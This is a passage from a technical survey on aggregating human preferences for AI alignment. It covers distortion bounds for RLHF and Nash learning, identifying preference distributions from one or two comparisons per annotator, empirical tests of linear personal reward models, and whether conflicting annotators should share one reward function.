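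They tested the method on two datasets. MovieLens contains 100,000 ratings of about 1,700 films by about 1,000 people. They approximated the ratings with nonnegative vectors for people and films, then drew 20 samples of 100 voters and 25 films for each number of features. The other dataset contains 100 people's ratings of five statements about abortion, and they represented each statement with a language-model embedding compressed to a few features.

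The optimised choices had the lowest worst-case distortion on both datasets, as expected, since they minimise exactly that quantity. Their lead appeared to grow with the number of features. Worst-case distortion fell as the number of features rose, which is more surprising because the theoretical lower bounds rise. The profiles used to prove those bounds may be unlike real ones. When the comparison used the fitted utilities instead of the worst utilities consistent with the rankings, even plurality performed well. But the film utilities came from a linear model, so the test cannot measure how much welfare is lost when people's preferences are not linear.

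### When comparisons are noisy

All of these results assume that voters report their rankings without error. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead assumes that each user's comparisons follow their own BTL model, so they prefer a to b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where u is their utility and a larger β means fewer errors. (This β is unrelated to those used above.) Utilities can be any numbers between 0 and 1 and need not be linear in any features. The paper measures distortion after an unlimited number of comparisons.

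Noise helps here because it reveals how strong people's preferences are. In the earlier example, 51 voters barely prefer A to B and 49 strongly prefer B. With accurate rankings, A wins by 51 to 49. With β = 5, the 51 choose almost at random and the 49 choose B more than 99% of the time, so B wins about 74% of comparisons.

The information is still incomplete. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

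(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

on some populations, however many users there are.

| β | Chance of choosing a response that is better by 0.5 | Lowest achievable distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 92% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 5.00 |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. The proof uses the fact that, for utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

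2σ(β(u − v)) − 1 ≤ (β/2) · u − (2σ(β) − 1) · v.

The left-hand side is the expected margin by which a response with utility u beats one with utility v. If u comes from the Nash lottery and v from the lottery with the highest total welfare, the average of the left-hand side is at least zero, because the Nash lottery does not lose. The Nash lottery's average utility is therefore at least 2(2σ(β) − 1)/β times the highest possible average, and the inverse of that fraction is the bound above.

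RLHF does worse. With no limit on how far training can move the model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the optimum, and at most on the order of β². When the model must stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. If developers choose the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, the distortion may be unbounded. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee in all these cases, measured against the best model within the same limit. Direct preference optimization is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

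Gölz and colleagues let RLHF give each response its own reward, so their results don't describe the linear reward models discussed in earlier sections. The loss comes from the weaknesses of the Borda rule and from the limit on training. The analysis also assumes that errors reflect weak preferences and that β is the same for everyone, so an annotator who has strong views but clicks carelessly would look almost indifferent.

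A high average can also hide poor results for part of the population. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the Nash guarantee to many overlapping groups of users at once by letting the lottery depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and measuring welfare with held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far below the worst-case bounds for precise choosers, although choosing among four coffees is a much easier problem than choosing among chatbot responses.

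## What can be learned when each annotator answers only one or two questions?

Most of the results so far assume that each voter ranks every candidate, but real annotators supply much less. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically don't keep annotator identifiers, so they may be able to attribute only one answer to any one person. Even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from the same user, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026).

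Single answers from many people can reveal a lot about the population, but each answer reveals very little about the person who gave it, since it only places their parameter vector on one side of a boundary. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) notes that with far fewer than d comparisons, no method can locate a user's ideal point.

### The voter distribution

Ge and colleagues treat the population as an unknown distribution over unit-length parameter vectors, and each voter's vector θ is a random draw from it. The designer chooses a direction q and shows the voter two responses whose features differ in that direction. The voter picks the first response if ⟨θ, q⟩ ≥ 0 and the second otherwise.

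The distribution must also be absolutely continuous, which means that no set of zero area on the sphere, such as a single vector, contains a positive share of the voters. A random voter then has zero probability of being indifferent between two different responses. The two camps in the six-candidate example violate this condition, but they would meet it if the vectors within each camp varied slightly.

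The first moment of the distribution is the average vector, θ̄. The second moment consists of the averages of θⱼθₖ for all pairs of features, the third consists of the averages of products of three weights, and so on. A moment is identifiable if unlimited voters would be enough to determine it. This definition does not address how many voters are needed for a good estimate.

### One comparison finds the average vector

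As explained in the previous section, the average vector ranks candidates by total welfare. An analyst can find it by asking each voter for one comparison in a uniformly random direction q, recording q if the voter picks the first response and −q if they pick the second, and averaging the results.

To see why this works, take a voter with θ = (0, 1) and the four diagonal directions. The voter likes (1, 1) and (−1, 1). They dislike (1, −1) and (−1, −1), which become (−1, 1) and (1, 1) when reversed. The first feature cancels out, and the average is (0, 1). The same happens over all directions of length one, by the symmetry that lets BTL fitting find this average from uniform comparisons. If s is +1 or −1 depending on the answer, then for each voter

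average of s·q = 2c_d · θ, where c_d = Γ(d/2) / (2√π · Γ((d + 1)/2)).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and c_d is roughly 0.4/√d. Since c_d is the same for every voter, averaging over voters gives 2c_d · θ̄, and each voter needs to contribute only one term.

The estimator in the paper uses answers of 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1:

θ̂ = (1/(c_d T)) · Σᵢ 1[⟨θᵢ, qᵢ⟩ ≥ 0] · qᵢ,

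where T is the number of voters. It drops the directions that voters dislike instead of reversing them, which halves the constant from 2c_d to c_d. Both versions give θ̄ on average, but the version with signs is less noisy and needs about half as many voters.

Ge and colleagues prove that O((d/ε²) · log(1/δ)) voters are enough to bring the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. With 768 features, the signed version has a typical error of 0.1 after about 120,000 voters. The factor of d comes from requiring accuracy for every candidate at once. For a single candidate of length one, regardless of the number of features, the standard error of its estimated average utility is at most about √(π/(2T)), or 0.01 after 16,000 voters.

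The method also works if voters make random errors according to the same BTL model, but the constant is smaller. With 768 features and comparisons of length one, a typical reward gap is only about 0.04, so voters pick the response they prefer about 51% of the time. Reaching the same accuracy then requires roughly 2,000 times as many voters.

### Opposite camps cancel out

Suppose responses have two features, detail and caution. In one electorate, half the voters have preference vectors close to (1, 0) and want more detail, while the other half have the opposite vectors and want less. A second electorate is divided over caution in the same way. Voters with opposite vectors give opposite answers, so both electorates split 50–50 on every question. If each voter answers only one question, we therefore can't tell the two electorates apart, however many voters we ask.

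The difference matters when choosing a response. A response at (1, 0) has an average utility of zero in both electorates, but in the first, half the voters get about 1 and half get about −1, while in the second nearly everyone gets about zero. One comparison per voter therefore cannot identify the second moment.

Economists had already faced this problem with consumers who each make a single yes-or-no choice. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) shows that such data determine only the density of people at each θ minus the density at −θ. This difference determines all the odd moments of the distribution, but not the even ones.

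If all the voters' vectors lie in one hemisphere, no two voters have opposite preferences that cancel out, so one choice per person identifies the whole distribution. The vectors lie in one hemisphere whenever there is some direction that everyone likes, such as a lower price. This is also the only case in which the strong version of Pareto optimality (PO), which covers all possible candidates, restricts the reward at all.

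Estimating the distribution is still difficult. Gautier and Kitamura show that the problem is ill-posed, meaning small errors in the vote shares can cause large errors in the estimate. Their estimator smooths the data to limit these errors.

### A second comparison, or a stronger question

A second answer from the same voter makes it possible to tell the two electorates apart. Suppose the first comparison offers more detail and more caution, (1, 1), and the second offers more detail but less caution, (1, −1).

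| Electorate | Yes to both | No to both | Yes to only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided over detail | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Divided over caution | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each question on its own still splits the voters evenly. What differs is how the two answers go together.

In general, the signed direction from each of a voter's answers averages to 2c_d · θ. If the voter's two directions are independent, multiplying feature j of the first by feature k of the second gives 4c_d² · θⱼθₖ on average, and averaging over voters gives the second moment. Answers from different voters would give only the product of the averages, θ̄ⱼθ̄ₖ. The developer therefore has to record which answers came from the same person, but not who that person was.

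The same argument recovers the kth moment from k answers, but Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per voter are enough for all the moments. One answer already identifies the average of any product of an odd number of weights. A product of an even number of weights can always be split into two odd ones. For example,

θ₁²θ₂² = θ₁ · (θ₁θ₂²).

The designer estimates each factor from one answer, multiplies each voter's estimates together, and averages the products over voters. On a sphere, the moments together determine the distribution, so two comparisons per voter identify it completely.

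A single graded comparison can also identify it. The voter reports whether they strongly prefer the first response, meaning ⟨θ, q⟩ is at least some threshold τ between 0 and 1. Two voters with opposite preferences can now both answer no if neither feels strongly. With τ = 0.5, half the voters in the detail electorate strongly prefer a more detailed response, while nobody in the caution electorate does.

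This works for almost every threshold, but at a few thresholds particular moments can't be fully determined. With three features, for instance, τ = 1/√5 (about 0.45) leaves part of the third moment undetermined. The designer must also control the size of the difference between the responses, and all voters must mean the same thing by "strongly".

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies a different model and likewise finds that pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify correlations between rewards, but that asking people to pick the best of three options is enough.

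The table gives the number of voters that Ge and colleagues prove sufficient, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend only on k.

| Questions per voter | What they identify | Sufficient number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | Average vector and other odd moments | d/ε² for the average vector |
| Two comparisons | Whole distribution | d/ε² for the second moment, (d + 1)^(3k+2)/ε² for the kth |
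| k comparisons, k ≥ 2 | Whole distribution | d^⌈k/2⌉/ε² for the kth moment |
| One graded comparison | Whole distribution, for almost every τ | No bound known |

With two comparisons per voter, estimating the second moment takes as many voters as estimating the average, up to a constant factor. The bound for the third moment is far larger, at more than 10³¹ voters with 768 features. This is an upper bound, so a better method might need far fewer, but for now the theorem shows only that estimating the third moment this way is possible in principle.

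### Objectives that depend on disagreement

The extra information allows a designer to consider how utility is distributed as well as its average. Ge and colleagues study three such objectives.

**Risk-adjusted welfare** is the average utility minus α times the standard deviation of utility across voters, where α ≥ 0 sets the penalty for inequality, so it depends only on the first two moments. **Nash welfare** is the average logarithm of utility, which ranks candidates in the same order as the geometric mean. **Top-choice welfare** scores a set of candidates by the average utility that voters get from their favorite in the set.

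In the earlier seven-candidate example, all three voters' vectors have the same length, so their utilities can be compared without rescaling. The other three candidates have negative utility for everyone.

| Candidate | Average | Standard deviation | Risk-adjusted, α = 0.5 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a* | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| c₁⁺ | 0.467 | 0.377 | 0.278 | 0.342 |
| c₂⁺ | 0.433 | 0.403 | 0.232 | 0.271 |
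| c₃⁺ | 0.400 | 0.424 | 0.188 | 0.215 |

No linear reward can rank the balanced candidate a* first, but risk-adjusted welfare can, because it is not linear in the candidates' features. It does so once α exceeds about 0.38. Nash welfare narrowly ranks c₁⁺ first. If the designer can offer three responses, maximizing top-choice welfare selects the three specialists and leaves out a*, since each voter then gets their favorite.

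Risk-adjusted welfare can violate PO. Suppose response Y gives everyone a utility of 1, while X gives 1.01 to 99% of voters and 1.81 to the other 1%. Everyone prefers X, but with α = 0.5, X scores 0.98 and Y scores 1. This can happen when utilities are linear and parameter vectors have length one.

With two comparisons per voter, O((d/ε²) · log(d/δ)) voters are enough to estimate risk-adjusted welfare to within √3 · (α + 1) · B · √ε, where B is the largest length of a candidate's feature vector. Halving this error bound takes 16 times as many voters, because the bound scales with √ε and the number of voters scales with 1/ε².

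For Nash welfare, utilities must be positive and lie in a known range from a to b. Ge and colleagues approximate the logarithm by a polynomial of degree k, whose average depends only on the first k moments. If r = b/a, the error is at most

((√r − 1)/(k + 1)) · (1 − 2/(√r + 1))^k.

The theorem defines r as a/b, but the proof uses b/a. If the highest utility is four times the lowest, two moments give an error of at most 0.04. If the highest is 100 times the lowest, the bound for two moments is 2.0, and reducing it to 0.11 takes ten moments.

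Ge and colleagues write that one comparison per voter is not generally enough for Nash welfare. However, a candidate's Nash welfare is defined only if every voter gets positive utility from it, which means that all the voters' vectors lie in one hemisphere. In that case, Gautier and Kitamura's result implies that one comparison per voter identifies the whole distribution of vectors, although estimating it may take many more voters.

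Choosing a representative set of responses depends on more of the distribution. The pair (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gives almost everyone a utility of about 1 in the electorate divided over detail, but close to zero in the electorate divided over caution. Ge and colleagues use the first 2Bd/ε moments, up to a constant factor, to come within ε of the best top-choice welfare. For five features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 moments. They acknowledge that such bounds require too many moments and that practical methods would have to rely on the first few.

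### Why this does not contradict the distortion bounds

As described in the previous section, no lottery can guarantee a distortion below the order of √d, even with every voter's full ranking. One comparison per voter can do better here because the designer can ask about any direction, whereas the distortion bounds of Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik apply when voters rank a fixed list of candidates.

In the earlier example with A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), the rankings could not show whether the 51 voters who preferred A were almost indifferent or cared only about the first feature. A comparison in the direction (1, −2) can distinguish these cases because it offers one more unit of the first feature and two fewer of the second. Voters who are almost indifferent would refuse this trade, while voters who care only about the first feature would accept it.

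The guarantees also measure different things. Distortion is a ratio, so it can be large even when the difference in welfare is tiny. The few-query result bounds the difference, so with probability 1 − δ the chosen candidate's average utility is within 2εB of the best. If the best average is 0.05, a bound of 0.1 does not rule out choosing a candidate with zero average utility.

### Learning one person's weights

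*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies the opposite situation, in which many comparisons come from a single linear utility function whose weights are nonnegative and add up to one. It distinguishes predicting answers to new comparisons from recovering the weights.

If the answers contain no errors and the pairs come at random from some distribution, the number of comparisons needed to predict new answers from the same distribution grows only in proportion to d/ε, where ε is now the error rate. But no number of comparisons is guaranteed to recover the weights. Suppose that in every pair, one response is better on every feature. Everyone picks that response, whatever their weights, so the answers are perfectly predictable but reveal nothing about the trade-offs between features.

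A designer who chooses the questions can avoid this. The algorithm works like a binary search, with each question roughly halving the possible range of one weight. It needs O(d · log(√d/ε)) answers to bring the weights within ε of the truth. At ε = 0.01, that is about 28 questions for five features but roughly 8,000 for 768 features, far more than any annotator would answer. Estimating the population's average vector also takes many answers, but each can come from a different person.

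Errors in the answers can help or hurt learning. Under BTL, the error rate depends on how strong the preference is, so how often a person chooses each response carries information even when one response is better on every feature. Earlier work that assumed BTL could therefore recover the weights from random pairs, provided the pairs varied enough in every direction.

The algorithm for chosen questions does not use this information. It repeats each question and takes the majority answer, which requires many repetitions when the options are almost tied. With five features, ε = 0.01 and BTL errors, it must repeat each question on the order of 640,000 times.

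### Can designers ask about any direction?

The results for populations rely on comparisons in every direction. With hundreds of features, two responses that differ in a random direction would differ slightly in every feature, and there may be no two sensible responses that differ in exactly that way. Ge and colleagues describe producing such pairs as an engineering problem, and they list how to learn from a restricted set of comparisons as an open question.

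Even if a designer could produce the pairs, people might not be able to judge them reliably. According to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), answers can be ambiguous when two options are too similar, and unreliable when they are so different that people have no common basis for comparing them.

If some directions are merely more common than others, a designer can correct for this by giving less weight to answers in the common directions. Gautier and Kitamura divide each answer's contribution by the estimated density of its direction. But that density is very hard to estimate with hundreds of features, and reweighting cannot replace directions that never occur. For example, if the two options in every comparison were equally cautious, the designer could not learn from the answers how much people value caution. *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients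 models* (2021) studies which additional assumptions about the distribution of preferences can make up for such limited variation.

### Do all voters have the same scale?

As the previous section explained, error-free comparisons cannot show how to scale one voter's utilities against another's. Ge and colleagues say that one comparison per voter identifies the candidate with the highest welfare, but they measure welfare with each voter's vector scaled to length one, which affects how much each voter counts.

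Suppose one voter cares about a single feature and another cares equally about 100 features, including that one. If each voter's weight vector has length one, the first voter's weight on the shared feature is 1 and the second's is 0.1, so it takes ten voters like the second to balance the first in a dispute over it. If the weights had to add up to one instead, as in the work on distortion, it would take 100.

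## Do people's preferences fit a linear model?

It makes sense to estimate a population's average weights only if each person's preferences come from weights on shared features. Three different claims tend to get run together in defence of this assumption:

- The last layer of a reward model is linear in its embedding.
- Some concepts correspond to directions in an embedding.
- Each annotator's preferences are a weighted sum of features that all annotators share.

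The claim about the last layer is true by construction. A typical reward model ends with a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, so, as Ge and colleagues point out, the reward is linear once we hold the embedding fixed. But this is a fact about the developer's model, and it would hold even if the annotators had picked responses at random.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, linear features of an embedding approximate some high-level concepts well. If formality is one of these concepts, responses become steadily more formal along some direction in the embedding space. Hollender and Kraiczy, who take the hypothesis from a 2023 paper by Park, Choe and Veitch, say it has been useful to researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks. They use it to motivate linear voters, as do Ge and colleagues in their work on few queries.

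However, a concept can be linear even when people's preferences about it are not. If three responses score 0, 1 and 2 for formality, a person may like the middle one best, and as explained earlier, no linear reward can match that preference. So the hypothesis supports modeling voters as linear only where people want as much or as little of a concept as possible.

Linear social choice needs the claim about annotators, and only data on people's choices can settle it.

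### Why the number of features matters

With enough features, a linear model can fit everyone's preferences, so assuming linearity doesn't restrict what those preferences can be. For example, if 1,000 people each have a reward function, however complicated, those 1,000 functions can be used as the features. Each person's reward function is then linear in the features, with a weight of one on their own function and zero on the rest.

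The claim that people's preferences fit a linear model is meaningful only if there are far fewer features than people or responses. The rewards form a table with a row for each person and a column for each response. If d features are enough, this table is the product of a table of people's weights and a table of responses' features, so its rank is at most d. The features and weights should also predict choices that were not used to fit them.

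Researchers fitted linear models to individuals' preferences before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. Noothigattu and co-authors did this in 2018 for the Moral Machine's trolley problems, as did the WeBuildAI project in 2019 for decisions about donated food. The designers of those systems chose a short list of features by hand, but for chatbots the features have to come from an embedding.

### Tests on real annotators

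The most direct evidence comes from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*. They start with a frozen embedding of 4,096 numbers, taken from an existing reward model, and learn B base rewards, each of them linear in the embedding. A person's reward is an average of the base rewards, with weights that are nonnegative and add up to one. If a_k is the parameter vector of base reward k and w_ik is person i's weight on it, then

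r_i(c) = Σ_k w_ik ⟨a_k, x_c⟩ = ⟨Σ_k w_ik a_k, x_c⟩.

This is the linear model with the added restriction that everyone's parameter vector is a weighted average of the same B vectors. Training uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) loss to fit the base rewards and the weights together. For a new person, the base rewards stay fixed and only the B weights are learned. Bose and colleagues chose B by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50.

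The experiments used two datasets of real people's choices. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. After filtering, 643 people supplied training data and another 643 served as new users, with about four comparisons per person available for fitting. In the other dataset, 40 paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts, and half of the workers served as new users.

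The comparison included two non-linear personal models. Variational preference learning (VPL) condenses a person's answers into a code and feeds it to a neural network. PAL places each person at an ideal point in a learned space and calculates rewards from the distance to that point. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | PRISM, people in the training data | PRISM, new people | Summaries, 100 comparisons per worker | Summaries, 150 comparisons per worker |
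|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled BTL | 64.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 63.7 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.5 |

LoRe comes first in every column, which is a good result for the linear model. But for people in the PRISM training data, PAL is only 0.2 points behind, well within the variation between repeated runs. These results don't show whether a weighted sum or an ideal point fits those people better. LoRe has a large lead on new people, for whom PAL does worse than the pooled reward.

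That lead may be due more to the small amount of data than to the shape of people's preferences. The PRISM training set has only about 2,500 comparisons, while VPL and PAL each have about 2.4 million parameters to fit and LoRe has at most 240,000. With so little data, a simpler model can easily perform better even if it describes people less accurately.

The small training set probably hurt the pooled reward as well. The pooled reward in *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), trained on 21,474 PRISM comparisons, predicted 64.0% of new people's choices, three points more than the pooled reward in the table. The two experiments used different base models and test sets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that LoRe's ten-point advantage on new people is partly due to a weak baseline.

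On the summaries, LoRe's lead over the pooled reward halved, from 5.6 points to 2.8, when each worker in the training data contributed 150 comparisons instead of 100. These workers had labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, so a much stronger test would be to fit linear and non-linear models to 2,000 comparisons per worker and see which predicts the other 2,000 better. That much data would make the comparison fair to the non-linear model.

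Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on simulated users and it predicted 94% to 96% of their choices. These users' rewards were weighted sums of the scores from ten existing reward models, so they were linear by construction. The result is therefore not evidence about people, but it gives an idea of how well the method works when its assumption is true. The gap between 95% and 71% may be partly due to non-linear preferences, but the simulated users also made no mistakes, supplied more comparisons, and chose between the best and worst of eight responses. Measuring how much of the gap is due to human inconsistency would require asking the same people the same questions twice.

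### How many features people need

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) uses the same weighted sum, but a neural network learns the base rewards and a person's weights can be negative. When each user answered 40 questions, accuracy on PRISM improved little beyond six base rewards.

If six features were enough, infeasible rankings would be a problem even for short lists, because six features allow only 15% of the possible rankings of ten responses. But the best guarantee on distortion would improve from about 55 to about 5, although learned features generally don't meet the conditions for that guarantee.

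The figure of six does not measure how much people's preferences vary, though. Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as a trade-off, since each extra feature adds a weight that has to be estimated from the same 40 answers. Most of the answers also came from a language model simulating PRISM's participants, because the method needs users who have judged the same responses and the real participants had not. Users simulated by one language model may well differ from each other in fewer ways than people do.

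Their comparison with non-linear models also used simulated users. They defined seven attributes, such as length, each with two opposite traits, and gave each user two traits, such as a preference for concise and informal answers, for a total of 84 users. The results below are percentages, described in the paper's text as a measure of how well each reward separates preferred from rejected responses, but in the caption as win rates.

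| Method | After 5 answers | After 10 answers | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 77 | 83 | 85 |
| VPL | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| PAL | 56 | 59 | 61 |

The preferences of a user who likes two traits are already close to a weighted sum of two features, so the linear model had an advantage from the start. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the learned base rewards, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". The method can therefore recover linear preferences that someone has built into the data, but this leaves open whether people have such preferences.

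They also tested 28 volunteers. Each volunteer's weights were fitted from 15 comparisons. The volunteer then made another 15 comparisons between a default GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to those weights, and volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This shows that personal weights carry useful information about real people, but not that a weighted sum is the right form, because no volunteer saw answers based on a non-linear model or a pooled reward.

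Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a similar model. They report that its advantage over a pooled reward grows with the number of annotators and with how much they disagree, and that it compares favourably with other personal models. They also derive a bound on how far the average loss on the training data can be from the true average over all users. With m annotators who make n comparisons each, its leading term is

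√(2g · (V_within/n + V_between) / m),

where V_within is the average variance of the loss within one annotator's answers, V_between is the variance of the average loss between annotators, and g depends only on the confidence level. More comparisons per annotator reduce only V_within/n, so the error never disappears while the number of annotators stays fixed. Suppose that the two variances are equal and the budget is 1,000 comparisons. Asking 1,000 people one question each makes this term about seven times smaller than asking ten people 100 questions each.

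Barreto and colleagues therefore suggest spreading comparisons over as many people as possible. This may be good advice for learning shared features, but the resulting data can hardly test the linear assumption. Some set of weights will fit a single answer, so showing that no weights fit a person's answers requires many answers from that person.

### More cautious results from 2026

Later work has mostly kept the weighted sum and questioned how well anyone can estimate it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) says existing personalisation methods of this kind are inaccurate and unreliable because they estimate each user's weights without drawing on patterns among other users and do not indicate how uncertain the estimates are.

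*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models trained to predict human ratings of personalised responses reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, and the better language-model judges did about as well. Trained human annotators agreed with each other only moderately. These results don't test linearity directly, but they give reason to discount findings that rely on language models to simulate users.

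Raj's main experiment allows people to differ in a more limited way. It models each person's score for a response, from 0 to 100, as

score = slope × pooled reward + offset,

with a slope and offset for each person. Individual estimates are noisy, so Raj pulls them towards the population average, and pulls harder when a person has given few ratings. On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, or 8.6%, compared with a single slope and offset for everybody.

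A positive slope changes the length of a person's parameter vector but not its direction, so the adjustment did not change the accuracy on pairs. Some of the apparent disagreement in ratings therefore comes only from differences in how people use the scale. A pooled reward's errors on choices must have another cause, such as parameter vectors that point in different directions, non-linear preferences or careless answers.

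Better predictions may not lead to better responses either. Raj cites a 2025 study by Rezk and co-authors that compared how well reward models predicted people's choices with how well the resulting language models served those people. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.08 to 0.31.

### Features that change during training

Every theorem so far takes the candidates' feature vectors as given. When a developer trains the whole reward model, annotators' choices change the features as well as the weights. If training moves the middle response in the formality example from 1 to 3, a positive weight ranks it first, which no weight could do before. The set of feasible rankings then depends on the votes, so an axiom such as pairwise majority consistency, which applies only when the majority ranking is feasible, no longer has a fixed meaning.

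Researchers working on personal rewards avoid this problem by freezing the features. Bose and colleagues never change the embedding, while Shenfeld and colleagues and Barreto and colleagues learn features from one group of people and then freeze them for everyone else. A new person's answers then affect only that person's weights, as the theory requires. But the learned features reflect what the original group disagreed about. If nobody in that group cared about regional spelling, the features may not track it, and then no choice of weights can express the preference of a newcomer who does care.

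Learned features also have no natural units. As Shenfeld and colleagues note, we can apply any invertible linear transformation to the features and a compensating one to the weights without changing any predicted preference. But the compromise between people can change. Suppose two voters have weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), both of length one. Their average puts 3 times as much weight on the first feature as on the second. If we divide the second feature by ten, the voters' weights become (1, 0) and (0.8, 6). After we scale both vectors to length one again, their average, converted back to the original units, puts about 11 times as much weight on the first feature, although neither voter's preferences have changed. So if a developer averages length-one vectors over learned features, the compromise depends partly on the arbitrary units that training happened to produce.

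### Principles instead of people

Hollender and Kraiczy avoid some of these difficulties by treating written principles as the voters. They were inspired by Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic that uses a list of principles to compare responses.

Linearity is easier to believe in this setting because a principle such as harmlessness is itself the kind of concept that the linear representation hypothesis covers, and more harmlessness is always better when judged by that principle alone. This argument does not apply to every principle, since "be polite without flattering the user" is best satisfied by a moderate amount of some quality.

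The data would also be closer to what the theory assumes. Few human annotators will compare hundreds of responses, but a language model can cheaply judge the same pair on each principle. For human judges, Hollender and Kraiczy argue that "which is more harmful?" is a clearer question than "which do you prefer?", so the answers should depend less on personal tastes, such as a liking for flattery.

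The biggest difference is in how often annotators are unanimous. Suppose that each annotator independently has a 95% chance of preferring a to b. Three annotators will all prefer a about 86% of the time, but 100 annotators will do so only 0.6% of the time. So with many annotators, Pareto optimality (PO) almost never applies.

Unanimity is more common when there are only a few principles. If three principles correspond to directions at right angles and two responses differ in a random direction, all three principles favour the same response a quarter of the time. With five principles, this falls to about 6%. Real principles are unlikely to be at right angles, and unanimity becomes more common if they tend to agree and less common if they conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do.

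PO can fail with only two principles, even when they are not close to opposites. The six-candidate example has just two different voters, one counted twice, and their parameter vectors are 104 degrees apart.

Anthropic reported that Constitutional AI made its models more harmless than ordinary RLHF did at a given level of helpfulness. This improvement is an average, so there could still be reversals on particular pairs. To measure how often they happen, a researcher could have judges compare many pairs on each principle, check whether a linear direction predicts the verdicts, and count the unanimous verdicts that a fitted reward reverses.

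*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses LoRe to learn personal rewards for the potential members of a jury, and notes that a person's weights on the base rewards cannot be negative. Therefore, if one response scores higher than another on every base reward, every person in the model prefers it. The base rewards could then serve as a small set of voters, similar to principles but learned from people's choices instead of written by a developer. Following these voters when they all agree would respect a preference shared by the whole population, to the extent that the weighted sum describes that population correctly.

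## Should conflicting annotators share a single reward function?

Every rule in the linear model returns one ranking for the whole population, whether it follows majorities or average welfare, so when people disagree, the ranking must go against some of their preferences. The main objection to majority-based axioms is that the same people can be overruled every time.

In an earlier example, 51% of voters had weights (1, 0) and 49% had weights (0, 1), and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) required following the 51% on every pair. LCPO would also follow the 51% on every pair. If the differences between responses point in random directions, the two groups disagree on about half of all pairs, and the 51% win all of those. Pareto optimality (PO) does not help the 49%, because it applies only to pairs on which both groups agree.

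In a legislature, majorities often shift from one issue to the next, so people who lose one vote may win another. But a single parameter vector scores the responses to every prompt, so a majority faction whose members always agree wins on every prompt. Averaging the annotators' parameter vectors gives a compromise in this example, but not if the groups want opposite things. If 51% of annotators have the vector (1, 0) and 49% have (−1, 0), the average is (0.02, 0), which ranks every pair of responses the way the 51% do.

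Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, add that such outcomes are unstable. If support for one of two responses rises from just below half to just above it, a model trained without any limit on drift switches from never giving that response to always giving it.

### When people need a common answer

One reply is that some decisions have to be the same for everyone. Suppose that 2% of annotators want a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the chatbot reflects their share by explaining it 2% of the time. Anyone who asks 50 times then has a 64% chance of getting the instructions.

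Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose using several reward functions but accept that a shared standard may be reasonable for safety. On highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population's views. They also worry that tailoring a model closely to each user, as personal reward models do, could create echo chambers.

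When a common answer is necessary, axioms at least make the choice of voting rule explicit. A developer who adopts PMC has openly chosen majority rule, and critics can dispute that choice. With an ordinary reward fit, critics would have to work out the voting rule from how the developer processed the data.

A single reward function can also favour different answers for different users, because each candidate includes its prompt. For example, it can favour short answers for users who ask for them. But this works only if users state what they want and the model can act on it. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that language models told to adopt a particular viewpoint are often inconsistent or fall back on stereotypes.

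### Several rewards that match the population's split

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward with a small set of rewards, each with a share of the total weight. For any two responses a and b, let p*(a, b) be the fraction of annotators who prefer a, and let p̂(a, b) be the combined share of the rewards that rank a higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂(a, b) − p*(a, b))² ≤ ε,

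where the average is over prompts and over pairs of responses from the starting model.

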